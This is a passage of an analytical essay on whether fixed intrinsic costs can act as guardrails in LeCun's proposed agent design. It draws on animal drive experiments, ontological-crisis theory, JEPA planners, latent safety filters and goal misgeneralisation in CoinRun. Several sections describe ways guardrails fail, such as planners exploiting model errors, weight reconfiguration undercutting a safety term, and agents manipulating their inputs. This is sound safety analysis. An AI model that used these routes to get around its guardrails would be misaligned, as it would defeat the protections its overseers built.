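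These children could see that they were bleeding, and adults could warn them about fire, but this was not enough to keep them safe. Pain registers immediately, whatever else a child is thinking about, and knowing the consequences of an injury is a poor substitute. LeCun could fairly cite this as a reason to give a robot an overload term in its intrinsic cost instead of relying on the robot to work out that damage is bad.

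### Rewards that met no need

Under Hull's drive-reduction theory, food is rewarding because it relieves hunger, so a rat should not work for something that does not relieve a drive. In 1950 Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby tested this with saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. Hungry rats preferred it to water and learned to choose the arm of a maze that led to it. Valenstein and Weber write in *Potentiation of Insulin Coma by Saccharin* that Sheffield and Roby regarded their studies as "essentially sham-feeding experiments".

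Rats exposed to saccharin for 165 days in a row liked it as much at the end as at the beginning, although it has no calories. In 1967 Elliot Valenstein reported that well-fed rats preferred a 3% glucose solution to saccharin, but that rats on short rations for 30 days preferred the saccharin. The hungry rats did drink some of the glucose, and other experiments have not always reproduced this result. Still, a drive that makes a hungry animal favour saccharin over sugar works against its purpose, which is to get the animal fed.

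Saccharin complicates the argument a little because it is not completely inert. Valenstein and Weber injected rats with enough insulin to kill about half of those that received no other treatment. Insulin lowers blood sugar, and drinking glucose protected the rats. Rats that drank saccharin died significantly more often than rats that drank water. The researchers could only speculate about the reason, but the sweet taste may have made the rats release extra insulin of their own, in preparation for sugar that never arrived. Saccharin may well change the state of the body, but this does not support Hull's theory, because the change would increase the need for sugar rather than reduce it.

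Neal Miller and Marion Kessen ran the opposite test in 1952, giving rats nourishment without taste. Hungry rats with a tube into the stomach chose between two arms of a maze, one rewarded with milk and the other with salt water. The rats learned to choose the milk arm even when the milk went straight into the stomach, so taste was not essential, but they learned faster when they drank it.

Later experiments made the mouth look more important. *Garvin L. Holman and Post-Oral Flavor Preference Conditioning* (Sclafani, 2016) recounts how Holman tried in the 1960s to repeat a well-known finding that rats would press a bar to have food pumped into their stomachs. In the original work, refrigerated food passed through a tube in the rat's nose and cooled its throat. When Holman warmed the food, far fewer rats pressed the bar, and some of those that did were licking and gnawing the bar as if eating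 it. When he used a bar that retracted, leaving little to gnaw, they did not press for food at all. They pressed again when he added a few drops of saccharin solution too weak to make them press on its own.

Electrical stimulation of the brain rewarded animals without any food. James Olds and Peter Milner discovered this effect in 1954, partly by accident. Norgren (2015) writes in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* that Olds was new to brain surgery and put his first electrode in the wrong place. Olds then noticed that the rat kept returning to the part of the table where it had been when he switched on the current.

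*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes experiments in which rats could press a pedal to give their own brains a shock lasting up to half a second. When the pedal did nothing, rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, mostly because it was in the way, and no more than about five times an hour after that. When the electrode was in a rewarding location, they pressed at least 200 times an hour, and as many as 7,000 in the best locations. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

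Olds also measured how much pain rats would endure to stimulate their own brains. The rats could stimulate themselves three times at one pedal, but then had to cross an electrified grid to reach another. Well-fed rats crossed for brain stimulation despite foot shocks far more painful than those that stopped rats from running for food after 24 hours without eating. Some electrodes had a weaker effect. A rat with one in the front of the brain pressed 1,000 times when it had one hour a day, but only about 1,000 times when it had 24 hours, so it seems to have had enough stimulation.

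In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats one hour a day with two levers, one for food and the other for brain stimulation. The rats could not eat at any other time. Those with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region that helps to regulate hunger and thirst, spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they did not eat enough to live. The experiment shows that the reward came from activity in certain circuits, which food normally causes and an electrode can cause more easily. It is not evidence that hunger is a badly designed drive, because the short feeding time made the choice unusually harsh and wild rats do not encounter electrodes.

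### Taste as an estimate

Digestion is slow, so if reward came only when a meal reached the blood, an animal would struggle to learn which of its many actions in the meantime had produced it. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain instead uses taste and smell to estimate what food will do for the body, and calculates the reward from that estimate. The body's state still changes according to what the food actually provides. Their main result is that collecting reward and staying near the set point require the same behaviour, but they point out that this holds only while the estimate is unbiased.

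A small error can make a drive impossible to satisfy, even when the set point and the formula stay the same. In the earlier example, an agent is 3 units short of energy and its drive is the square of the shortage, so a 2-unit meal earns a reward of 8. A drink that tastes like 2 units but contains no energy also earns 8. The agent is still 3 units short, so the next drink earns another 8. It can keep earning reward from the drink forever, whereas real food would earn it at most 9 before it was full.

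Learning can sometimes correct the estimate. In Duriez and colleagues' model, each drink moves the estimate towards the drink's actual effect. If each drink corrected a tenth of the error, the agent would value the false food at less than half its original estimate after seven drinks. Real rats need some such correction, because a salt-depleted rat with no experience of lithium chloride likes it as much as ordinary salt. Lithium chloride activates the same taste nerves, but it makes rats ill and does not relieve a sodium shortage. Potassium chloride does not activate those nerves, and the rats show little interest in it. The mistake presumably did little harm while rats rarely came across lithium.

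These estimates show up in recordings of brain activity. Zachary Knight's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, studies AgRP neurons, which promote hunger. In *Sensory Detection of Food Rapidly Modulates Arcuate Feeding Circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) found that these neurons quietened when a hungry mouse was presented with food, before it had eaten anything. Researchers had long assumed that the cells track hormones and nutrients in the blood and fall silent as an animal fills up. The size of the effect depended on how palatable the food was and how badly the mouse needed it.

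This left it unclear why mice eat at all if their hunger neurons switch off when they see food. In 2016 the same laboratory reported evidence in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* that hunger outlasts the neural activity that causes it. The researchers stimulated the neurons, stopped, and only then gave the mice food. One minute of stimulation made mice eat more afterwards, and the effect built up over 30 to 60 minutes until they ate nearly as much as mice that had fasted overnight.

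Thirst works in a similar way. People feel relief long before the water they drink has been absorbed. In *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026) had animals drink water without absorbing it. Their thirst neurons still quietened in proportion to the amount they drank, and stayed quiet for tens of minutes after they stopped. Licking or swallowing alone did not have this effect, because water had to pass through the mouth. The effect faded when the researchers repeated the sham drinking. The animals had learned to expect water in the mouth to reach the blood, and stopped expecting this when it no longer happened.

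The relief of a cold drink feels like a basic drive being satisfied, but Liu and colleagues' evidence suggests that, in LeCun's analogy, it is closer to the critic, a trained prediction of a later state of the body. Experience can correct this prediction because the body eventually measures its own water. The taste for saccharin, by contrast, lasted through 165 days without any benefit from it. These were different experiments on different drives, so the comparison is only suggestive. But an innate estimate would probably persist like this, since whatever protects it from drifting also prevents experience from correcting it.

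Even the checks the body makes after food is swallowed are proxies for nourishment. Rats and mice learn to prefer a flavour if researchers pump certain nutrients into the stomach while they drink it. Sclafani reports that hungry mice came to prefer a flavour paired with a glucose look-alike that their bodies could not use for energy, but not one paired with fructose, which does provide energy. The likely explanation is a sensor in the gut that binds glucose and its look-alike but not fructose. For most of the history of mice, anything that set off this sensor was probably worth eating.

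A robot's designers would face the same regress. They could check a camera's estimate of whether a patient is in pain against a heart-rate monitor, and the monitor against a questionnaire. Each check might catch errors in the one before, but none measures the patient's welfare directly.

### Diets, contraceptives and appetite drugs

Researchers give rats saccharin, but people invent such stimuli for themselves and each other, most successfully with food. In a trial published in 2019, Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health admitted 20 adults to a hospital ward for four weeks. Each person spent two weeks on ultra-processed food, such as industrially made packaged snacks and ready meals, and two weeks on minimally processed food, in random order. The meals offered on the two diets contained similar amounts of calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and people could eat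 as much as they liked.

Participants in the trial ate about 500 calories a day more on the ultra-processed diet than on the other diet. They gained 0.9 kg in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the other. The trial was small and short, and it did not show which property of the food was responsible. People may have eaten more because the food was softer and they ate it faster. But participants lived on a ward, which ruled out many of the usual explanations, such as shopping habits and price. Their innate appetite was the same on both diets, yet they ate very different amounts when the food changed.

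Keramati and Gutkin's model gives tasty food a bonus, and real appetite seems to include something similar. In UCSF's account of the 2015 work (2015), Knight observed that wanting dessert after dinner "doesn't require hunger at all".

Contraception separates a drive from its evolutionary function more completely. For most of human history, sexual desire led to children often enough that people did not need to evolve an equally strong wish for the largest possible family. Reliable contraception lets people satisfy sexual desire and decide separately whether to have children. The United Nations estimated that women had 2.25 children each on average in 2024, compared with 3.3 in 1990, and that fertility in more than half of all countries was too low to replace the population. Contraception was only one cause of this decline. Education, lower child mortality and the cost of raising children also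 affect how many children people want, but contraception let people act on those wishes, so fertility could fall without any change in sexual desire.

People use GLP-1 drugs to alter the hunger drive itself. GLP-1 is a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. It contributes to the feeling of fullness, but the body breaks it down within minutes. Semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy, imitates GLP-1 and remains active for about a week, so a person can feel fairly full after eating little. In a 2021 trial by John Wilding and colleagues, nearly 2,000 adults who were overweight or obese received weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo for 68 weeks, along with advice on diet and exercise. Those on semaglutide lost 14.9% of their weight on average, compared with 2.4% for those on the placebo. Participants followed for a year after the trial regained about two-thirds of the weight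 they had lost.

The regained weight suggests that the patients had not learned to be less hungry and that their innate appetite returned when the injections stopped. LeCun requires an intrinsic cost that learning cannot change, and human hunger largely meets that requirement. People have still found out how hunger works and changed the signals it depends on. They did something similar with pain in the nineteenth century, when surgeons began to use general anaesthetics.

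Semaglutide and anaesthesia usually do people good, so neither clearly supports one side. Semaglutide restores the link between appetite and health that cheap, tasty food had weakened. Anaesthesia turns off pain, a guardrail, while a surgeon removes a tumour. In each case the person relies on other motives, such as wanting to live longer, to judge that following the drive would be harmful. An agent that could overrule its guardrails only when following them would be a mistake would be very useful, but its designers would have to rely on its judgement, which they added the guardrails to avoid.

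A drive can also change by accident. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes Parkinson's patients who took drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors. At least 15% developed compulsions, such as gambling, shopping or pursuing a hobby, and these typically declined when doctors reduced the dose. The patients did not seem to enjoy the activities more than before. Berridge distinguishes "wanting" a reward from "liking" it, and his experiments on rats support the distinction. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine showed no interest in eating, yet their faces showed the usual signs of pleasure when they were given something sweet. Designers who copied animal drives would therefore need to decide whether to copy wanting, liking or both.

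### How far the analogy reaches

Defenders of LeCun can reply that evolution has no intentions, so contraception does not defeat anybody's purpose. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, and sexual desire helped them spread, but people never agreed to serve that end and have no obligation to. This is a good reason not to regard childless couples as malfunctioning. It is less helpful to designers, who would be in evolution's position but would care whether the drive still achieved what they built it for. An agent that had found a way to satisfy the drive without achieving that purpose might be content, as most users of contraception are.

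Designers also have advantages that evolution lacked. They can think about likely failures in advance and rewrite a cost term in an afternoon. Innate drives evolved before saccharin and electrodes existed, and evolution corrects a faulty drive only if the fault reduces the number of surviving offspring over many generations. But innate drives have been tested for far longer than any software. Thirst has kept animals alive through droughts and migrations for hundreds of millions of years, while vast numbers of animals with faulty drives died or left fewer offspring. A new guardrail has no such record. Since a sweetener can mislead even a drive with that history, designers should not expect their first attempt to do better.

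The drives that matter most to LeCun's case are social. He and Hinton both appealed to parents' protection of their young, a drive that has survived modern life rather well. People have fewer children now, but most look after the ones they have, and adoptive parents love children who carry none of their genes. One possible reason is that a parent responds to a particular child who is present and whose distress is hard to ignore, while sexual desire leads to children only through a chain of events that technology can interrupt. If so, designers should base guardrails on people's actual condition wherever they can, and avoid terms that protect people only through some further consequence.

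Parental drives also depend on cues. A cuckoo lays its egg in a reed warbler's nest, and the chick pushes out the warblers' own eggs or young. The warblers respond to the chick's rapid begging call, which sounds like a whole brood of hungry warblers, and feed it until it is several times their size. Some host species have evolved better defences, such as rejecting eggs that look wrong, but cuckoos have evolved better imitations in turn.

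Human kindness is harder to misdirect than this, partly because people can reason about who needs help. But most people also live among others of roughly equal ability, who can refuse to cooperate with them, damage their reputation or call the police, so it is hard to tell how much of their good behaviour comes from innate drives alone. LeCun's proposal has to work for machines that surpass people in every domain, and no human has ever been in that position. Absolute rulers probably come closest, and they have often abused their power.

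## Does a fixed cost keep its meaning when the world model is learned?

The intrinsic cost in LeCun's design scores states that perception and the world model supply. Both modules learn, so the cost's input is not stable. A rat's sweet receptors, by contrast, stay much the same whatever the rat learns, so saccharin keeps producing the same signal.

If perception keeps learning, the numbers it passes to the cost may change meaning, and the frozen cost will then measure the wrong thing. If designers freeze perception too, the cost keeps its meaning, but the agent can't represent harms that its original training left out. For example, a hospital robot's encoder, the network that turns camera images into a representation, might never have learned to distinguish an oxygen tube from a loose cable. A cost that relies on this encoder can't penalise snagging the tube without also penalising snagging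 the cable.

### When the axes rotate

Suppose the robot's state consists of just two numbers, the distance to the nearest person and the distance to the lift, both in metres. The designers hard-wire a proximity term that is 1 when the first number is below 1 and 0 otherwise. Engineers later retrain perception on better data, and the new version mixes the two distances:

$$z_1' = 0.8\,z_1 + 0.6\,z_2, \qquad z_2' = -0.6\,z_1 + 0.8\,z_2$$

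Geometrically, the axes have rotated by about 37 degrees. The rotation loses no information, since anyone with the new numbers can work out the old ones, and the world model can predict as accurately as before. But the frozen term still uses the first number:

| Distance to person | Distance to lift | First number, before | First number, after | Proximity term, after |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 (correct) |
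| 0.5 m | 4 m | 0.5 | 2.8 | 0 (wrong) |
| 3 m | 4 m | 3.0 | 4.8 | 0 (correct) |

The robot now incurs no intrinsic cost for driving close to people, except near the lift. Engineers who tested the new version only in the lift lobby would find nothing wrong with it.

Real representations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and training usually doesn't assign any particular one to represent distance. Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026), in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy*, cite a proof by Klindt and colleagues that a certain kind of JEPA training recovers the underlying variables of the world up to a linear map. This is useful for prediction, but a linear map can rotate, stretch and mix the axes, so the number in a given position may mean different things after two equally good training runs.

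Training can also favor a change in what the cost measures. LeCun's paper allows the gradient of the cost to pass back into perception and the world model for learning as well as planning. If training adjusted perception to lower the cost, perception could learn to represent people as farther away than they are. Designers can avoid this particular problem by not using the cost to train perception.

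If the change is exactly linear, designers can also undo it. They can run the same images through the old and new versions of perception, find the linear map from the new outputs to the old ones, and apply it to each new state before it reaches the cost. For a representation of 192 numbers, 192 images would be enough in principle if they were varied enough. The repair is much harder when the new model divides up the world differently.

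### Carrying a goal into a new model

An agent with such a new model faces what de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of states and objects in the agent's model. His example is an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, leaving the agent unable to evaluate its goal.

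The method in his paper keeps the old goal and looks for a translation $\phi$ from the states of the new model to those of the old one. Each new state then has the value of the old state it translates to, or an average if it could translate to several. A program searches for $\phi$ together with a reverse translation $\phi^{-1}$, and prefers pairs that let each model imitate the other. To test a pair, it translates a state into the other model, applies an action there, translates the result back and compares it with the direct prediction. It minimises

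$$\sum_{x}\Big[D\big(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\,\phi\big) + D\big(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\,T_1^x\,\phi^{-1}\big)\Big]$$

plus similar terms for the sensor readings. Here $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ contain the old and new models' predictions for action $x$, and $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

De Blanc tested this with an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. Its sensors can detect whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. In the best result from ten runs, the new end cells translated to the old ones, the second and fourth cells translated to the old second and third, and the middle cell translated to the old second or third with about equal probability. The agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

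The goal survived partly because the sensors identify the end of the corridor. A guardrail on an interior cell would translate less well. Suppose the designers had given the old second cell a cost of 1 because it contained a stairwell. After translation, the second cell would have a cost of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. If the stairwell is in the middle cell, it would have only about half its intended cost, while a harmless cell would have the full cost. The method can't determine which cell the designers meant, because it compares only the structure of the two models.

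The translation also cannot account for a new kind of harm. If the old model treated oxygen tubes as cables, the new model's states for tubes and cables will probably both translate to the old state for a cable and receive the same cost. Since the cost of a new state is an average of old costs, it can never be higher than the worst cost in the old model. The translation preserves old judgements where the two models correspond well, but somebody still has to judge how bad new kinds of harm are.

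The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same and that each model has a finite number of states. Its author calls it ad hoc and impractical for large models, and meant it to start a discussion. It is far from able to handle a modern world model with thousands of continuous numbers.

### What built planners minimise

Researchers who build planners with JEPA models have mostly avoided the problem by using costs with very little content of their own. For the robot arm in *V-JEPA 2*, the distance to the goal picture after actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$ is

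$$E(a_{1:T}) = \big\lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s,\, z) - z_g \big\rVert_1$$

where $z$ represents the current camera image, $s$ is the position of the arm and gripper, $P$ predicts the representation after the actions, and $z_g$ represents the goal picture. The double bars add up the absolute differences between corresponding numbers. If engineers retrained the encoder, they could run the goal picture through the new version, and both sides of the comparison would change together. A hard-wired threshold on a single number has no picture that they could run through again.

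In this case, the researchers froze the encoder, which they had trained on general video, and trained only the predictor on robot data. The arm grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it picked up and placed the cup in 80% and the box in 65%. For picking and placing, the researchers also supplied two intermediate pictures. The cost contained no guardrail, so the trials did not test one.

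The arm encountered a physical version of the rotated axes. Its model had to infer from a single camera which way the arm would move in the picture, often with the robot's base out of view. This caused errors in the model, and the researchers tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well. Even then, in one reaching task, the predicted cost was lowest for a move of about 5 cm when the correct move was 10 cm. The arm can correct such an error by taking another image and moving again, but that might be too late if the error concerned how close a robot's hand would come to somebody's face.

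Newer work ties the representation more closely to physical quantities. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, trained an encoder together with two small extra networks. One had to work out the robot's action from the representations before and after it. The other had to recover measured physical states, such as positions and velocities, from two consecutive representations. The researchers then compared planning with and without the physical measurements, using 50 problems for each task and averaging over three training runs:

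| Simulated task | Success without measurements | Success with measurements |
|---|---:|---:|
| Moving between two rooms | 94% | 100% |
| Reaching with a jointed arm | 63% | 85% |
| Pushing an object | 83% | 98% |
| Moving a cube with a robot arm | 85% | 87% |

The planner still minimises the distance to a goal picture and does not use the extra networks. None of the four tasks tested a safety term either.

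A guardrail could still benefit from a network like the second one. Designers could write the proximity term in metres and take the distance from the network's output. After each update to perception, they would retrain the network against a distance sensor so that its output stayed in metres, and the proximity term would not have to change. This would work only for quantities they can measure during training, such as distance and speed. No comparable instrument measures whether a patient is frightened.

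### Plans that look cheap because the model is wrong

Even a cost that measures the right thing can give the wrong value, because the planner applies it to predicted states and some of the predictions are wrong. When the planner searches for plans with a low cost, it also favors plans whose cost looks low because of these errors.

In the earlier corridor example, waiting costs 12 and squeezing past the person costs 14, including 10 for proximity. Suppose the world model wrongly predicts a comfortable gap in 1% of the plans for squeezing past, so that those plans appear to cost 4. A planner that evaluates one plan for squeezing past has a 1% chance of being misled. The arm in *V-JEPA 2* evaluates 800 action sequences in each round of its search. A planner that evaluated 800 plans for squeezing past would find about eight with this error and choose one of them over waiting. If the errors were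 independent, its chance of finding none would be about one in 3,000.

In practice, similar plans tend to share the same mistake, so errors are not independent. The robot may be lucky and never try a plan of that kind, but once this sort of planner finds one low-cost plan, it tries more like it. The proximity term works correctly throughout, but it is scoring a scene that will not happen. This differs from Byrnes's worry, which was that a frozen network would misjudge scenes.

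In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a simulated car that never entered a hazardous area. When they had the model predict a drive into that area, the car in the prediction disappeared from the hazard and reappeared somewhere safe. The model tended to turn unfamiliar events into familiar-looking results, so the dangerous drive appeared to end safely.

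That makes the mistake hard to catch by inspecting the predicted state. In one test with the car, a filter that checked only whether the state looked familiar recognised 56% of the unsafe states. Checking the state together with the action raised this to 87%.

There is some theory about how much damage model errors can do to a task. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, define regret as the difference between the best achievable chance of reaching a goal and the chance under the agent's chosen plan. For a plan of $T$ steps, they prove that the average regret is at most

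$$2\,T\,c\,\sqrt{R}$$

where $R$ measures the model's error for the worst action and $c$ depends on how common the relevant states are. Cutting the error to a quarter halves the bound, while doubling the length of the plan doubles it. The theorem assumes that each action has only one possible result.

This result covers the plan the agent selects, so it accounts for a planner that exploits the model's errors. But it averages over starting points and goals, which is not enough for a guardrail, because a model with a very small average error could still be wrong in the few situations where somebody gets hurt.

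### Guardrails in a learned representation

The most direct experiments on this question involve safety filters. A safety filter lets a person or another program control the robot and takes over when it predicts danger, so it is closer to a hard constraint than to one term in a weighted sum. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built such filters for failures difficult to define in code, such as spilling sweets from an open bag.

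For the sweets, the researchers labelled images by hand as safe or failed and trained a small classifier on the frozen world model's representations. Its score $\ell(z)$ is negative when state $z$ is a failure. They then used the world model to estimate the best outcome the robot could still achieve from each state if it cared only about avoiding failure:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

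Here $z'$ is the predicted state after action $a$. $V$ is negative if the robot has already failed or can no longer prevent a failure. At each step, the filter predicts the result of the proposed action and substitutes a safer action if $V$ would be too low.

The filter can therefore respond before a failure is visible. In one simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. When the arm hit the outer blocks too hard, $V$ was negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, but the classifier registered a failure only at step 28, after they had fallen. The filter reduced the share of trials with a fallen block from 36% to 20%.

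Nakamura and colleagues also tested the filter on a real robot arm lifting a bag of Skittles, using a controller that had learned a bad way to lift it. The arm spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, it dropped a single sweet.

The same filter worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the encoder represented the bags as similar, while the world model could not predict how differently the M&M's bags would move. Gaps in training data can also make a filter too cautious. When the researchers trained a car's world model on data without right turns, the filter treated positions as unsafe if the car could avoid a crash only by turning right.

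Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even with a perfectly calculated $V$, the robot would only do its best to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". The world model also has to be trained on some failures to predict them. The researchers collected 150 demonstrations of spilled Skittles for this purpose. Nobody could do the same with injured patients, although simulations might provide some substitute.

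The later filter by Seo and colleagues treats ignorance as a danger in its own right. For the block and Jenga tasks, they trained five small networks to predict the next state. The networks had different random starting values, so they tended to agree about familiar actions and disagree about unfamiliar ones. If the disagreement exceeds a limit, the filter treats the predicted state as a failure. They tested this in 1,000 simulated trials in which a robot had to pull the middle block from a stack of three while leaving the top one resting on the bottom one:

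| Result | No filter | Earlier type of filter | Filter with uncertainty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Failure | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Safe success | 58% | 68% | 72% |
| Ran out of time | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| Actions overridden | 0% | 7% | 38% |

The new filter halved the failure rate compared with no filter, but it overrode more than a third of the robot's actions, and one trial in five still failed. A cruder measure of uncertainty reduced failures to 18%, but the robot ran out of time in 28% of trials. In a test with the simulated car, the filter misclassified 5% of unsafe states as safe when it accounted for uncertainty, compared with 30% when it didn't.

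The result depends heavily on how much disagreement the filter tolerates. In another car test, it recognised 95% of unsafe states at the chosen limit but only 43% when the researchers raised the limit by 0.3. They had set the original limit with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples kept out of training. This method ensures that the filter rarely mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one, but it doesn't guarantee that the opposite error, which is more dangerous, will be rare.

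Sometimes even the backup action leads to an unfamiliar situation. Seo and colleagues propose that the robot then stop and ask a person for help. Stopping is sensible for a robot playing Jenga, as theirs did, but less so for one that is halfway through lifting a patient.

### What each remedy gives up

All these planners and filters keep the world model fixed once they are in use. The experiments therefore show that a cost can be useful on a learned representation, but they do not test whether it stays useful while training continues to change the representation. LeCun's design would need the cost to be useful in both cases.

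One remedy is to connect the cost directly to a sensor. LeCun's list of drives already includes costs of this kind, such as those for excessive force and a low battery. A force reading means the same thing however perception changes. The planner still needs a learned prediction of the future force, but the sensor supplies the true value a moment later, so the agent can keep correcting its predictions. But sensors cover few of the harms people care about. A distance sensor, for example, can't tell a person from a trolley. De Blanc also objects that an agent's inputs are only a proxy for what happens in the world, and that the agent may try to manipulate whatever supplies them.

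Freezing the encoder allows a more sophisticated cost, but *V-JEPA 2* acknowledges that the information in a representation limits what a model can do with it. Designers could use two models, one that keeps learning and plans the tasks, and an older frozen one that checks each plan against the guardrails. But the frozen model would have little basis for judging plans that involve unfamiliar tools or places, and the agent would produce more of these plans as it became more capable.

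Designers could also retrain the cost whenever the representation changes. They would keep the labelled images, run them through the new encoder, train the classifier again and have people check it before release. The classifier for the Skittles has only two layers, so retraining it would take little compute. The labels would preserve the designers' meaning across versions, and people could add examples of newly discovered harms, which a frozen cost does not allow.

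But the cost would then no longer be immutable, because anyone who controlled the labels or the approval process could change the guardrail. If the world model changed every night, people would have to check the guardrails every morning, and they might well miss a fault that did not appear in the lift lobby.

Designers can penalize uncertainty without listing the harms in advance. At least one JEPA planner, PLDM, already has a cost based on disagreement between models, according to Arnez and Gomez-Villa. But the penalty would work against LeCun's curiosity drive, and designers would have to decide which should prevail. Seo and colleagues themselves suggest that future robots could seek out uncertainty, within safe limits, to improve their world models. The penalty also misses mistakes that all the networks share. For example, five networks trained on the same misleading data may agree on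 a wrong prediction.

These remedies can work together, especially on a machine that can do harm in only a few ways. A hospital robot could have a hard-wired stopping distance, measured by a laser scanner, and a learned filter for subtler problems such as snagging tubes. An agent that runs an energy grid could have hard-wired limits on voltage and load. But the harm from an outage depends on who loses power and what they were using it for, and the agent would have to predict that with the part of its world model that keeps changing.

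## Does the fixed cost decide what the agent does?

Even if a laser scanner gave the hospital robot's proximity term an accurate distance at every moment, the term would still affect the robot only through other modules, most of which learn. In LeCun's design, the configurator sets the term's weight, the critic replaces the term beyond the planner's horizon, and the reactive policy acts without it.

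### Changing the weights

When the robot meets somebody in a narrow corridor, waiting has a cost of 12. Squeezing past has a cost of 4 for the delay, plus the weight on proximity. With a weight of 10 the robot waits, but if the configurator lowers the weight below 8, the robot squeezes past. The proximity term still registers the close pass as the designers specified, and no cost function has changed.

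Designers could forbid any proximity weight below 10. The configurator could then get the same result by raising the weight on delay:

| Proximity weight | Delay weight | Cost of waiting | Cost of squeezing past | Robot's choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 10 | 1 | 12 | 14 | Wait |
| 7 | 1 | 12 | 11 | Squeeze past |
| 10 | 1.5 | 18 | 16 | Squeeze past |

The robot waits only while the proximity weight is more than eight times the delay weight. A minimum weight for a guardrail is therefore of little use without a maximum for every competing weight.

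Whether the configurator would neglect proximity depends on how engineers train it, which LeCun leaves largely open. If they reward it for deliveries per hour, neglecting proximity is an easy way to raise that number. If they train it on the intrinsic cost with the designers' original weights, most of the incentive to do so disappears.

The configurator also directs perception towards whatever matters for the task. A robot searching a drawer for a key might fail to represent a nurse's hand in the same drawer, and the proximity term would be zero whatever its weight. Designers could avoid this by giving the guardrails their own sensor input that the configurator cannot control.

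A forum post, *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, calls the configurator especially critical because it is people's only way to change the agent's motives. One reader pointed out that the agent's cost function may change from one moment to the next, so the agent might spend resources on a change in the morning and spend more to reverse it in the afternoon. The post describes planning as more promising, since people could inspect a plan for catastrophic results before the agent acts. But it also warns that, depending on the training, the world model or the configurator might learn implicit policies, which would be harder to inspect.

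### What the critic learns

The critic has to predict the cost of new states from the states in its memory. Suppose nearly all of the robot's close passes have happened in the lift lobby, because crowds gather there. The critic might learn to predict a high cost for crowds or for the lobby, and either would fit its memory equally well. If it learns to predict a high cost for the lobby, the robot will go through a ward full of visitors to avoid an empty lobby.

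The planner can correct this once the visitors come within its horizon, because it then applies the intrinsic cost directly to the predicted close passes. But by then the robot may be somewhere with no good options.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a mistake of this kind in the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and is the only source of points. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still handled the obstacles well but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

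This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one it was trained on. The reward was correct throughout, but the agent did not use it to choose its moves.

Langosco and colleagues examined the agent's critic using 950 images from the game. It gave much higher values to the end of the level than to other places, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They also built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The critic gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall, but the agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had apparently learned to assign high value to the wall and the policy had learned to move right, although the researchers had trained both on the same correct reward.

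This agent had no planner. An agent that planned by scoring predicted states with the true reward would have gone back for the coin, provided the coin was within its planning horizon. The result is therefore evidence about the trained parts of LeCun's design, not about the planner.

A second experiment by Langosco and colleagues is relevant to subgoals, which LeCun's configurator would pursue with learned costs. An agent needed keys to open chests and earned points only for the chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it made sense to collect every key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless.

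### Acting from habit

When the reactive policy acts, LeCun's cost module still calculates the cost of the current state and stores it. The robot therefore records that it has come too close to somebody only after it has done so. The record can help train the critic, and engineers could use it to find bad habits.

This policy copies the planner, which gives it a better training signal than the CoinRun policy had. But the ambiguity remains, because in the training levels a plan to reach the coin and a plan to reach the wall consist of the same moves.

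Habits could also account for much of what the agent does. Planning occupies its world model, but the agent can run several reactive policies at once. A robot might plan its route while steering, opening doors and moving its arm from habit.

The policy can also influence the planner, because LeCun lets it propose the planner's initial action sequence. A planner that improves this sequence in small steps may settle on a plan close to the policy's proposal, even when a very different plan would have a lower cost. If designers raise the weight on proximity in a new version, the planner will respond at once, but the policy will keep producing the same actions as before until somebody retrains it.

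### How much variety is enough?

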